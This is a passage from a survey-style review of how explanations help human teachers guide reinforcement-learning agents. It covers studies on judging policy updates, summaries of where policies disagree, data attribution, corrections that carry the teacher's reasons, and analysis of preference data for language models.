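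Twenty people looked at the two trees from the test with the upright humanoid, and all recognised that the trees represented different preferences. The researchers then explained that the first tree represented a preference for a straight posture and asked whether the second represented a preference for a bent one, and 85 percent agreed.

These results show that people can read the trees, but the test was easy. Every pair of trees that participants saw had different preferences, so always answering "different" would have scored 100 percent. The second question was also leading. The participants had not given the advice and did not teach the agent afterwards, so the study does not show whether teachers would give better guidance after discovering that an agent had rejected some of their advice.

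### Five rounds of corrections

An agent may follow its teacher's guidance and still get worse. People tend to overlook this because they assume updates are improvements. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it less accurate. Their own experiment tested which display best helps teachers judge whether a policy update has improved an agent.

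The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and an exit. It scored 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one and −2 for a red one. Stepping into lava cost 3 points and every step cost 0.1. Participants knew these values, passed a short quiz and played three practice games themselves. They then taught the agent in five rounds:

1. The participant watched the agent play on one board.
2. The participant went back through the game and, wherever the agent had made a poor choice, named a better action.
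3. The system compared these corrections, and those from earlier rounds, with policies from a set of six that the researchers had trained in advance. It selected the policy that agreed with the most corrections.
4. The system showed the old and new policies side by side.
5. The participant accepted the new policy or kept the old one.

Well-meant corrections can produce a worse agent under this procedure. If a teacher mostly corrects the agent's steps near lava, for example, the closest match may be a policy that avoids lava but picks up red balls.

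The researchers recruited 308 people online and excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. The remaining 280 were in four groups, which differed in what they saw after each update:

| Group | What people saw after an update | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice that the agent had changed, with no option to reject the new policy | 69 |
| Same board | Both policies on the board that the participant had just corrected | 62 |
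| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
| Contrasting board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Solomon and colleagues then checked whether each participant had ended up with the better of the two policies, both on the board they had corrected and on average across the 18 boards.

### What the familiar board concealed

Across the 18 boards, people who saw the contrasting board chose the better policy significantly more often than every other group. Their advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for people who saw the same board (p = 0.0002). The two groups differed little when the update had improved the agent, so the contrasting board did not simply make people suspicious of all updates.

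Seeing the same board helped people judge the agent on that board better than seeing the contrasting board did. When the new policy was an improvement on that board, people who saw it on the same board chose correctly 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for those who saw the contrasting board (p = 0.004).

A figure of 42 percent means that people who saw the same board accepted most of the updates that made the agent worse, even though the researchers had warned everyone that this could happen. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that feedback helps, but the display may also have misled people. In the group without demonstrations, 74 percent of updates improved the agent's score on the board that people had corrected, but only 65 percent improved its average across the 18 boards. So at least 9 percent of all updates must have helped on the corrected board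 without helping overall, which is about a quarter of the 35 percent that brought no overall improvement. A teacher who saw one of these updates on the corrected board would have had good reason to accept it, even without assuming that feedback helps.

The experiment doesn't show how strongly people who see no demonstration assume that guidance helps, because that group could not reject updates. Accepting every update would also have been a reasonable strategy in this task, since it would have been correct about 65 percent of the time. Assuming that guidance helps does little harm when the agent rarely gets worse.

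### Better agents, similar satisfaction

The choice of display also affected the final agents. Agents from the group that saw the contrasting board scored an average of 9.77 across the 18 boards, significantly higher than the 9.02 with a random board (p = 0.037) and the 8.11 without a demonstration (p < 0.0001). Solomon and colleagues write that these agents also outscored those of the same-board group, but they do not report a significance test for that comparison.

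The display accounts for only part of the gap between 9.77 and 8.11, because people without a demonstration also could not reject a bad update. The comparison with a random board is fairer, because both groups could reject updates and saw two policies side by side. The difference there was 0.75 points, less than a fifth of what the agent earns for one blue ball.

This is direct evidence that a better explanation can improve the teaching outcome. However, the gain may have come entirely from people rejecting bad updates. Solomon and colleagues do not report whether people who saw the contrasting board also gave better corrections in the next round. Better corrections would show that people had learned something from the display about how to guide the agent.

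At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more game for a bonus. People who had seen the contrasting board chose the agent most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group and borderline compared with the other two groups (p = 0.068 and 0.078, both one-tailed). Within the contrasting-board group, people who chose the agent had better agents than those who chose to play themselves. In the other groups, people's choices showed no such link to how good their agents were.

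Satisfaction with the explanations was similar in all three groups that saw demonstrations (4.98 out of 7 with the same board, 4.90 with the contrasting board and 4.61 with a random board). People who saw the same board agreed most strongly that the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06, against 4.55 for the contrasting board, p = 0.042). They were probably right, since they could compare the agent's behaviour before and after in the places they had corrected. But a researcher who relied on this questionnaire would have picked the display that led people to accept most of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues suggest using both the same board, to show what the corrections did, and the contrasting board, to show whether the agent has improved elsewhere.

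### Would this work without the right answer?

The system found the contrasting board by scoring both policies with the true scoring rule. A system that has this rule could average the scores over many boards and reject bad updates without asking anyone. But in most interactive training, the teacher is needed because the system lacks a complete rule for what the teacher wants.

A system could use its own reward instead, but it would miss changes that matter only to the teacher, such as a new route past the ward where patients are sleeping.

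The board with the largest difference can also give a false impression of the overall change. If a new policy scores 0.5 points more on 17 boards and 5 points less on the 18th, its average is 0.19 points higher. But the display would show the one board where it does worse, and the teacher would probably reject the policy. The high proportion of correct choices in the experiment suggests that this didn't happen often with these six policies. A system could reduce the risk by also reporting the number of boards on which each policy did better.

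The six policies also made the task easier because the researchers had trained each one fully and with different priorities, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava. Any two of them were therefore likely to differ visibly on some board. When an agent learns continuously, one round of guidance may change its behaviour in only a few states, or make it erratic for a while. Teachers might then see no difference, or reject an update that would have led to a better policy after more training.

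### Finding where two policies disagree

A system can look for differences in behaviour between two policies without knowing the true score. The algorithm in *I Don't Think So*, by Amitai and Amir, runs one policy and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, it saves the state and lets the second policy continue from there for a few steps. It then returns to the saved state and resumes the first policy. After ten runs, the policies swap roles, because the policy in control determines which states come up.

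Since this can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, the algorithm ranks them by where they lead. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and values a state by adding the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. Then it calculates

importance of a disagreement = difference in value between the two states where the policies end up

Suppose the delivery robot's old policy passes a trolley on the left and the new one passes it on the right. Both reach the same door a few steps later, so the importance is 0. In another place, the old policy drives to the lift and the new one drives into a dead end. In the two sets of Q-values, the lift has values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the dead end has values of 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0, so the system would show this disagreement first. The summary has five such pairs of clips, chosen so that they don't overlap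 much.

In the first of two experiments, 74 people compared agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreements identified the better player significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent. One HIGHLIGHTS clip made the best agent look indecisive because it showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

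In the second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to speed, distance or keeping to the right-hand lane. Disagreements helped significantly in only one of the two comparisons, partly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. The method made no significant difference to people's confidence or satisfaction in either experiment.

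All of these agents had finished training without human guidance. Solomon and colleagues adopted the idea of showing where policies differ, but selected boards by the true score. So no one has tested whether teachers can recognise a harmful update from disagreements ranked by Q-values.

The ranking would probably do worse than the true score because, like HIGHLIGHTS, it depends on Q-values, which a harmful update may distort. But the algorithm can record where the chosen action has changed without using Q-values.

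### Better, or just different?

A disagreement between two policies doesn't show which of them is right. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate differences in ability from differences in preference. They classify a disagreement as a matter of preference if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choice. The method converts each agent's Q-values into probabilities by the rule for random exploration with a temperature of 1, takes the highest probability for each agent, and requires the average of the two to be above a threshold such as 0.8.
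- Both agents value the state about equally, with a difference of less than about 0.1 after rescaling.
- After a fixed number of steps, both agents are about equally satisfied with where their own choice has taken them.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied, its choice probably reflects poorer ability. Gajcin and colleagues apply this to cars merging into another lane. A cautious agent slows down and merges behind another car, while a faster one merges in front. The system looks for features of the final states, such as speed, that differ significantly between the two agents, and reports which values each prefers.

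This would be useful to a teacher who wants to know whether an update has made the robot clumsier or given it different priorities. But the test of confidence depends on the scale of the reward. At the junction, the robot's preferred corridor has a probability of only 59 percent. If an update swapped the values of the two corridors, the new policy would give the other corridor the same 59 percent, and the method would discard the disagreement that the teacher cares about most. If the designers had measured every reward in units ten times smaller, all the Q-values would be ten times larger, the probability would be 98 percent, and the disagreement would count. Yet a robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would behave the same way on either scale.

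### Tracing an update to the data behind it

If an update is harmful, the teacher will want to know which guidance caused it. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. This is difficult in reinforcement learning because every update changes the policy, which changes the data the agent collects next.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. In each round, the agent collects a batch of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's advantage, and PPO uses the batch to update the policy. For each record, the method calculates the direction in which that record pushes the network's parameters. The record's influence score is the dot product of this direction and the direction that would increase some target, such as the probability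 of a certain action or an estimate of the agent's total reward.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and moving them in the direction (1, 2) makes the robot more likely to take the long corridor. A record that pushes the parameters by (0.5, 0.25) gets a score of 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so it makes the long corridor more likely. A record that pushes them by (−1, 0.2) gets a score of −0.6, so it makes the long corridor less likely.

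In a frozen-lake task, Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign, so the agent learned to repeat bad moves. When they removed harmful records in every round, agents in several tasks needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing records at random made the agents worse, so the gain came from choosing which records to remove.

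The records in these experiments are the agent's own experience, not a teacher's guidance. The method was also tested on a language model that learns from "human feedback", but a reward model scored the outputs, and the influence scores were for those outputs, not for any person's judgement.

With reward shaping, a system could separate the two sources. Suppose the robot nearly always takes the short corridor, then tries the long one, where the teacher has added a bonus of 0.5. Without the bonus, the long corridor's advantage would be −0.4, and training on this record would make the robot less likely to go there again. With the bonus, the advantage is 0.1, and training makes the robot more likely to go there again. A single score for the whole record hides this reversal. A system that stored the bonus separately could calculate the score with and without it and show the teacher the difference.

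Researchers have also applied attribution to human guidance outside this kind of online training. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimated how each demonstration affects a robot that learns by imitation. They ran the trained robot several times and scored each run 1 for success and −1 for failure. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. Robots trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected in this way, performed as well as the best existing systems in a simulated benchmark. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for faulty preference judgements in the data for a language model's reward model. Human annotators examined 100 judgements that the method had flagged and considered 47 wrong.

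Both methods work on a fixed set of data, so they avoid the problem that guidance changes what an agent experiences next. Neither study showed the scores to a teacher to see whether the teacher's guidance improved. Min and colleagues did test whether scores could help an inexperienced judge imitate an expert, but they simulated both the judge and the expert.

A teacher who received such scores during online training would have to treat them with caution, because a score from a single round could lead the teacher to withdraw good advice. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a record's influence over several rounds, including its effect on the data that the agent collects later. In a spacecraft-landing task, some records that steadied the craft looked harmful within a single round but proved helpful in the long run.

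To test their scores, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained the agents over two rounds and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation between the two (1 is a perfect match in order, 0 is no relation) was 0.19 for one simulated walking robot and 0.22 for another. The simpler technique that Hu and colleagues build on reached 0.06 and 0.14. Scores this imprecise can still help a program that discards thousands of records, because the errors partly cancel out, but they are a poor basis for telling a teacher that a particular piece of advice did harm.

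## Corrections that include the teacher's reasons

A teacher might mark the delivery robot's turn into the short corridor as bad because of the sleeping patients, a wet floor or an urgent parcel for someone upstairs. The robot receives the same mark in each case, although each reason applies to different trips. Some systems therefore let the teacher add a reason to a correction, in a form that helps the learner work out where the correction applies or which parts of the situation matter.

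### An explanation the teacher can rewrite

In *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), the system explains the agent's action by filling in a sentence template, and the teacher corrects the agent by changing the entries in that template.

Their agent plays a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros. When it does something foolish, the teacher pauses the game, goes back to the frame where the mistake began, and asks why the agent acted as it did or why it didn't do something else. The answer covers four things:

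- The features behind the choice. The system looks at states of similar value in which the policy takes the same action, and reports the two feature values that occur most often.
- The risk. The system translates the estimated probability of a bad outcome into words, from "certain" to "impossible".
- The immediate goal. The system simulates two seconds of play and names the part of the reward that grows most, such as making progress or killing an enemy.
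- The alternative. The system compares the likely results of another action. If the teacher asked why the agent didn't jump, it also looks for a change in one feature that would have made the agent jump.

In one scene, the agent ran straight into an enemy. According to its explanation, running right was certain to be safe and would make progress. A teacher can see from this that the agent does not expect the collision, so a larger penalty for dying is unlikely to help. The researchers' results fit this reading. They trained eight new agents with changed rewards, which took three to seven hours, and six learned to avoid two other mistakes, but none stopped making this one.

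The wording can also hide a risk, because any probability up to 10 percent counts as "impossible". An agent that takes a 10 percent risk ten times has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident.

The teacher makes the correction with menus, and the system then retrains the agent for that situation:

1. The teacher selects the features that should have mattered, a better action and a goal, such as jumping right to kill an enemy at a certain distance.
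2. The system builds a small training environment that matches those features.
3. The agent starts by repeating the teacher's action. After that, it follows its old policy 80 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The random share grows by five percentage points after every failure. Reaching the teacher's goal is the only reward.
4. Practice stops after three successes, or after too many failures, and the system computes a new policy from what happened.
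5. The new policy replaces the old one in every state that has the selected feature values. The system also adds a tenth of the new value estimates to the old ones.

The whole process takes 5 to 30 seconds, so the teacher soon sees what the correction did.

The features the teacher selects determine how many states the correction applies to. The agent describes a scene by the contents of nine squares (three possibilities each), six yes-or-no features and the position of the nearest enemy. A correction that specifies only the enemy's position applies to about 1.26 million combinations of the other features, though most may never occur. If two corrections with conflicting goals cover similar states, the agent may behave in ways the teacher did not want.

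### Thirteen people repair a game character

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning to repair an agent that failed at three places in a level. Eight of the participants had a background in computer science. Twelve participants got the agent to finish the level. The other could not fix the last fault, in which the agent jumped in circles in front of a trapped enemy. The three repairs took 25 minutes on average.

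Only eight of the 13 could make every change they wanted. The researchers attribute this to the agent's limited features and the short time span the system covers. A teacher could not ask for a change that depended on a detail the agent did not record, or on events many seconds apart.

The study shows that people can repair an agent this way, but everyone who made corrections saw explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped. Fast retraining alone may have been enough for them to succeed. Most participants said the most useful parts were the fields for the best action and the goal, which they used both to read the agent's plan and to change it. Nine preferred to ask only why the agent had not taken the action they had in mind. Only one named the comparison that answers a "why did you" question as the most useful part.

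### Marking what matters in the picture

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes EXPAND, a system for agents that learn from images. These agents have no named features to put in a menu, so the teacher points to parts of the image instead. EXPAND regularly replays one of the agent's recent games, and the teacher marks actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the things that mattered for the decision. Software can find and follow objects, so often the teacher only has to remove the boxes around irrelevant ones.

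EXPAND then makes five copies of the image, in which it blurs everything outside the boxes to different degrees. The agent still learns Q-values from the game's reward, but it now also has to reduce two further losses. (A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its designers want, and training tries to make it smaller.)

The advantage loss expresses the teacher's judgement of action a in state s:

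loss for a good action = highest Q-value in the state − Q(s, a)

loss for a bad action that has the highest Q-value = Q(s, a) − (next-highest Q-value − 0.05)

A bad action causes no loss unless it has the highest Q-value. At the junction, the Q-values are 5.0 for the short corridor, 4.6 for the long corridor and 1.0 for the stairs. If the teacher approves of the long corridor, the loss is 0.4, and training narrows the gap between the two corridors. If the teacher disapproves of the short corridor, the loss is 5.0 − (4.6 − 0.05) = 0.45, and training pushes its value below the long corridor's. Disapproval of the stairs changes nothing, since the robot would not choose them. Unlike COACH, this method assumes that the teacher judges whether an action is right, regardless of what the agent used to do.

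The invariance loss expresses the teacher's reason:

invariance loss = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(blurred s, a)| over all actions and blurred copies

Suppose the robot's camera image shows a poster on the wall, and the teacher leaves it outside the boxes. If blurring the area outside the boxes lowers the short corridor's Q-value from 5.0 to 4.4 and leaves the other two Q-values unchanged, the average difference is 0.2. The robot would then turn into the long corridor instead, so the poster, or something else outside the boxes, was affecting its choice. Training reduces this difference until the Q-values for both images are alike.

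The two losses combine as follows:

total feedback loss = advantage loss + 0.1 × invariance loss

EXPAND calculates the advantage loss on the blurred copies too, so the agent also learns from each judgement how to act when irrelevant parts of the image look different.

### Half an hour at a driving game

Guan and colleagues first used programs as teachers in a simple taxi task and four Atari games. Trained agents judged the actions, and hand-written rules drew the boxes. In the taxi task and in Pong, EXPAND needed about 35 percent less experience to come close to the best policy. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and ladders, it did no better than learning from judgements alone.

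As controls, the researchers also tried blurring the whole image and cropping it at random. Neither helped the agent, and in some tasks they made it worse, so the benefit came from what the boxes contained, not just from extra training images. In another variant, the researchers trained the agent's own attention map to resemble the boxes, but this agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

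Three graduate students taught an agent to overtake as many cars as possible in the driving game Enduro. The researchers ran each method three times, with at most 30 minutes of teaching per run. Agents taught with boxes learned faster, from an average of 2,026 judgements compared with 2,405 without boxes.

Giving both methods the same amount of the teacher's time is a fair test of whether reasons are worth the effort. But three runs with three teachers are too few to show how large the benefit is, or whether it would hold for people who know less about machine learning. The counts of judgements also probably overstate how much the teachers did, because they come to more than one a second and the system copied each judgement to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier. The 16 percent drop in the count is therefore only a rough measure of the work the boxes added.

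### What should have happened instead

A box marks what matters in a scene but doesn't show what the agent should have done. *Accelerating the Convergence of Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2021 paper by Karalus and Lindner, adds this information to TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's judgements. It uses counterfactuals about actions and about states.

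For the delivery robot, a counterfactual about the action might be "you should have taken the long corridor", which the learner could treat as approval of the long corridor in the current state. A counterfactual about the state might be "the short corridor would have been fine if the patients had been awake", which the learner could treat as approval of the short corridor in a different state. Without the counterfactual about the state, TAMER might apply the criticism of the short corridor at every hour of the day.

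Karalus and Lindner report that both kinds of counterfactual made TAMER learn faster. This is plausible, because the teacher gives a second judgement along with each original one, but this takes more thought each time. To show that counterfactuals save effort, an experiment would have to hold the teacher's time constant, as the Enduro test did.

### Which moments decided a comparison

A teacher comparing two clips may decide because of a single stumble, but the learner is told only which clip the teacher preferred. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) proposes that the teacher also mark the time steps that decided the choice. Karalus chose time steps rather than features because many robots record sensor data that most people cannot interpret.

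The method compares these marks with the steps on which the learned reward currently depends. It makes small random changes to the recorded states and actions, measures how sensitive the predicted reward is at each step, and adds up the results for all features. This gives an importance I, which it converts into a probability that the teacher marked the step:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−I))

The annotation loss is −log p for a marked step and −log(1 − p) for an unmarked one. For example, if I is 2, p is 88 percent. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher marked the step and 2.13 if not, so training strongly discourages the reward model from depending on unmarked steps. The method softens the marks slightly in case the teacher is mistaken. A structural loss, which is the sum of all the importance values, favours rewards that depend on only a few steps. The reward model minimises

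preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

Karalus tested this with programs as teachers on three simulated robots, one walking, one running and one hopping, with 700 comparisons per run and ten runs in each condition. When the teachers made no errors, average rewards during training were higher with marks for all three robots, but the difference was conclusive only for the hopping robot. The agents trained with and without marks ended up equally good. When the teachers made typical human errors, the marks still helped significantly in several cases.

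The simulated teacher had an advantage over a person because it chose its marks by measuring which parts of each clip mattered to a fully trained policy. Karalus acknowledges that marking steps takes more mental effort, but argues that faster learning may compensate by reducing the number of comparisons needed. The experiment does not test this, because both methods received 700 comparisons.

### Ticking reasons on a list

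In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people gave simpler reasons. They compared 350 pairs of drives by a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons for their preferences, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A neural network then learned to predict both the preferences and the ticked reasons from the same internal description of the drive, so the reasons can affect the learned reward.

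The researchers also tried a penalty that needs no input from the teacher and keeps the learned reward small and stops it from changing abruptly between steps. They trained policies on the original reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. Three people then compared drives without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Training of the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred in blind test, weight 0.1 | Preferred in blind test, weight 0.2 |
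|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons improved on preferences alone in every column, but the penalty gave larger improvements. Adding reasons to the penalty kept the robot farther from obstacles. The success rate rose at the lower weight and fell at the higher one, and the blind test results changed little. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by making the learned reward steadier, as the penalty does, rather than through the information they contained. Randomly shuffled reasons would be a good control for this, like the whole-image blur in the tests of EXPAND.

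### When the teacher doesn't know the reason

All these methods assume that the teacher can name the relevant reason. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a household robot that has handled ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when it has to fetch a glass one. Someone watching might blame the coffee table. Their method helps the person find the cause:

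1. The person demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. The system edits the image of the scene by changing named concepts, such as the mug's material or colour. It looks for the smallest number of changes that would make the robot act as in the demonstration.
3. The system shows the failed run and a successful run in the edited scene, for example with a ceramic mug.
4. The person decides whether the changed concept should matter for the task.
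5. If it should not, the system copies the demonstration into scenes with every other version of that concept and trains the robot on the copies.

In a pilot study, none of five people could pick the relevant concepts better than chance without such help. Two listed too many because they didn't know what would affect the robot, and the other three listed too few. For instance, someone whose task was to have an object put on a blue pan might select the goal's colour but not its shape, not realising that the goal could be something other than a pan.

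In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses to failures in three simulated environments. They identified the cause significantly more often when they saw the edited runs than when they saw only the failure (p < 0.001 in each environment). This is partly because the edit shows which concept was changed. If the same people answered before and after seeing the edited runs, as the described procedure suggests, a second look may also have helped.

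Once people know the cause, they must still decide whether the robot should ignore it. The robot should ignore the material if the person wants any mug, but not if they consider the glass object a cup. In 79 percent of cases where the concept mattered to the goal the researchers had assigned, people correctly refused to have the robot ignore it. In the other 21 percent, the system would have created training examples of the wrong behaviour.

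Peng and colleagues found that robots adapted faster with the better-informed answers. However, a program supplied the demonstrations, the robots learned by imitation, and the researchers simulated the effect of people's answers by choosing the right concept as often as people had. The study shows that an explanation can improve the reasons people give, but the researchers did not test a teacher working over several rounds with an agent that learns from reward.

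### Remarks in the teacher's own words

Recent systems use language models to interpret reasons that teachers give in their own words. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person corrects a car or robot arm by hand and can comment at the same time. The comment only helps to interpret that one correction, unlike the instructions that rewrite a whole driving program.

The reward is a weighted sum of given features, such as the distance to traffic cones. A language model reads the remark, picks the features it concerns, and estimates how much each weight should change and how clearly the remark implies this. For each feature, the underlying model leads to this update:

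change in weight = (d + s/q) / (1/p + 1/q)

Here d is how much the physical correction changed the feature, and s is the change in weight suggested by the remark. A large q means the remark is vague. A large p lets the weight change freely, and the system makes p large only for features the remark is about.

Suppose a driver steers away from some cones and thereby also passes a puddle at a greater distance, so d is 1 for both. The other numbers are invented for illustration:

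| Remark | Change in weight for cones | Change in weight for puddles |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.5 for both) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Stay away!" (p = 0.5, s = 0.3, q = 5 for both) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "Stay far from the cones!" (cones: p = 0.5, s = 0.9, q = 0.5; puddles: p = 0.005, no suggested change) | 0.7 | 0.005 |

Without a clear remark, the car would learn to avoid puddles too. The vague remark does not resolve the ambiguity, so it sensibly has little effect on what the car learns from the steering.

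In simulations, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 percent compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining them with language. In two user studies, people found it significantly easier to understand and more collaborative, and preferred the behaviour it learned.

Some research on language feedback does not involve a human teacher. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes feedback from tools, other models and the agent itself. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the teacher is a language model with private information such as the correct solution. A person who has to work out what went wrong without that information may give much less reliable reasons.

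### Omitted reasons and missing features

The methods differ in what they show the teacher, and also in what they do with anything the teacher leaves out:

| Method | What the teacher sees of the agent's reasoning | Effect of leaving something out |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Explanations | Main features, expected risk, goal and alternatives | The correction applies whatever the value of the omitted feature |
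| EXPAND | Only the chosen action | The agent learns to ignore the unmarked region |
| Marked time steps | Only the two clips | The learned reward depends less on the unmarked step |
| Ticked reasons | Only the two drives | The model learns that the reason did not apply |
| Edited scenes | A change that would have led to success | The demonstration applies only to the original scene |
| QuickLAP | Only the planned movement | The weight of an unmentioned feature hardly changes |

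A teacher who objects to the short corridor because of the patients can give this reason without knowing how the robot chose its route. But if the robot wrongly expects a locked door in the long corridor, the teacher can correct this expectation only if the system reveals it.

Omissions are most dangerous in EXPAND. If a teacher forgets to mark a person stepping out of a doorway, the system blurs the person and trains the robot to judge the scene as if the person were not clearly visible. In QuickLAP, if a driver forgets to mention pedestrians, the weight the system gives to pedestrians barely changes. Three of the five people in the pilot study by Peng and colleagues left out relevant concepts, so omissions may be common. A system could reduce the damage by treating something as irrelevant only if the teacher has said so, and asking about anything the teacher hasn't mentioned.

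Some reasons, such as the sleeping patients, may have no counterpart in the learner's features. The teacher can't draw a box around patients who are behind a closed door, and a list of reasons may not include noise at night. Free language lets the teacher mention the patients, but QuickLAP still has to turn the remark into a change in existing weights. If the closest feature is distance from people, the robot might start to keep away from everyone, including the nurse waiting for the parcel. A system should therefore tell the teacher which features it is about to change, or that none fits, before it learns from a remark.

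## Explanations in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. One response can take thousands of actions, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

The guidance often comes from many people. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, much as people compared clips of simulated robots. A reward model learns from their choices and then supplies the reward for training the policy. For mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer instead.

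Language-model training divides the teacher's job between annotators and developers. Annotators judge responses but don't see what the model learns from their judgements. Developers decide which judgements to use and change the data, the reward or the algorithm, mostly between training runs. Most explanations in this field are therefore for developers.

### What the annotators' choices would teach

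Developers can examine preference data before they train on it. The method that Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present in *What's in My Human Feedback?* has three steps:

1. An existing model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. There are 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
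2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the system drops the feature if the results don't match its values.
3. A regression estimates how well each feature predicts the annotators' choices, allowing for the length of the responses:

log-odds of choosing response A = α + β × feature + γ × difference in length

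If β is 0.5 and the odds are even, increasing the feature by one standard deviation raises the probability of choosing A to 62 percent.

The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so developers can run them before paying for annotation. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, for example, a model can't learn anything about formality from the data. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. In one, the responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed more in content.

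The third step showed that datasets can contradict each other. On LMArena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers, a refusal lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, the refusal was correct and the winning response was unsafe. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points.

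A feature that predicts annotators' choices may not be the reason for them. In a third dataset, responses that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they found the topic irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to mark down responses that stress sustainability where it is relevant.

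Movva and colleagues used the LMArena finding to change the data. They reversed the choice in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (chance is 25 percent), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Here, people read an explanation, judged that the guidance was harmful and corrected it. But they trained only the reward model, by supervised learning, and did not use its scores to train a policy.

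The method's main advantage is that it can find a problem with refusals before anyone suspects one. Once somebody suspects the problem, a simple search could find many of the same pairs. According to Movva and colleagues, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method for turning preference data into written principles, missed this preference.

The features also show where annotators disagree. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. A developer could let the model adapt to each user's formatting preferences without adapting to their politics.

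### Letting people correct what a model infers

The person who makes a choice can also check what the system infers from it. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between movies. A language model had generated ten dimensions for each task, such as emotional depth for movies. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw the three strongest inferences about them, such as that they loved emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could adjust it on a five-step scale.

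The table compares the resulting models of people's preferences with models that used the same choices but no corrections. A positive preference score means that participants favoured the summary that was based on their corrections.

| Type of correction | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, movies | Preference for summary, dilemmas | Preference for summary, movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
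| Adjust | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Every figure except the −0.7 is a statistically significant improvement. People who could keep or remove inferences about movies clearly preferred the summary that included their corrections, although the corrections did not make predictions more accurate. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just told the system. The comparison isn't exact, because participants rated summaries made with earlier settings, and the researchers chose the settings behind the accuracy figures afterwards.

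Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices. The study involved neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning of a language model, so it does not show whether such corrections would produce a better policy.

### Directions inside the model

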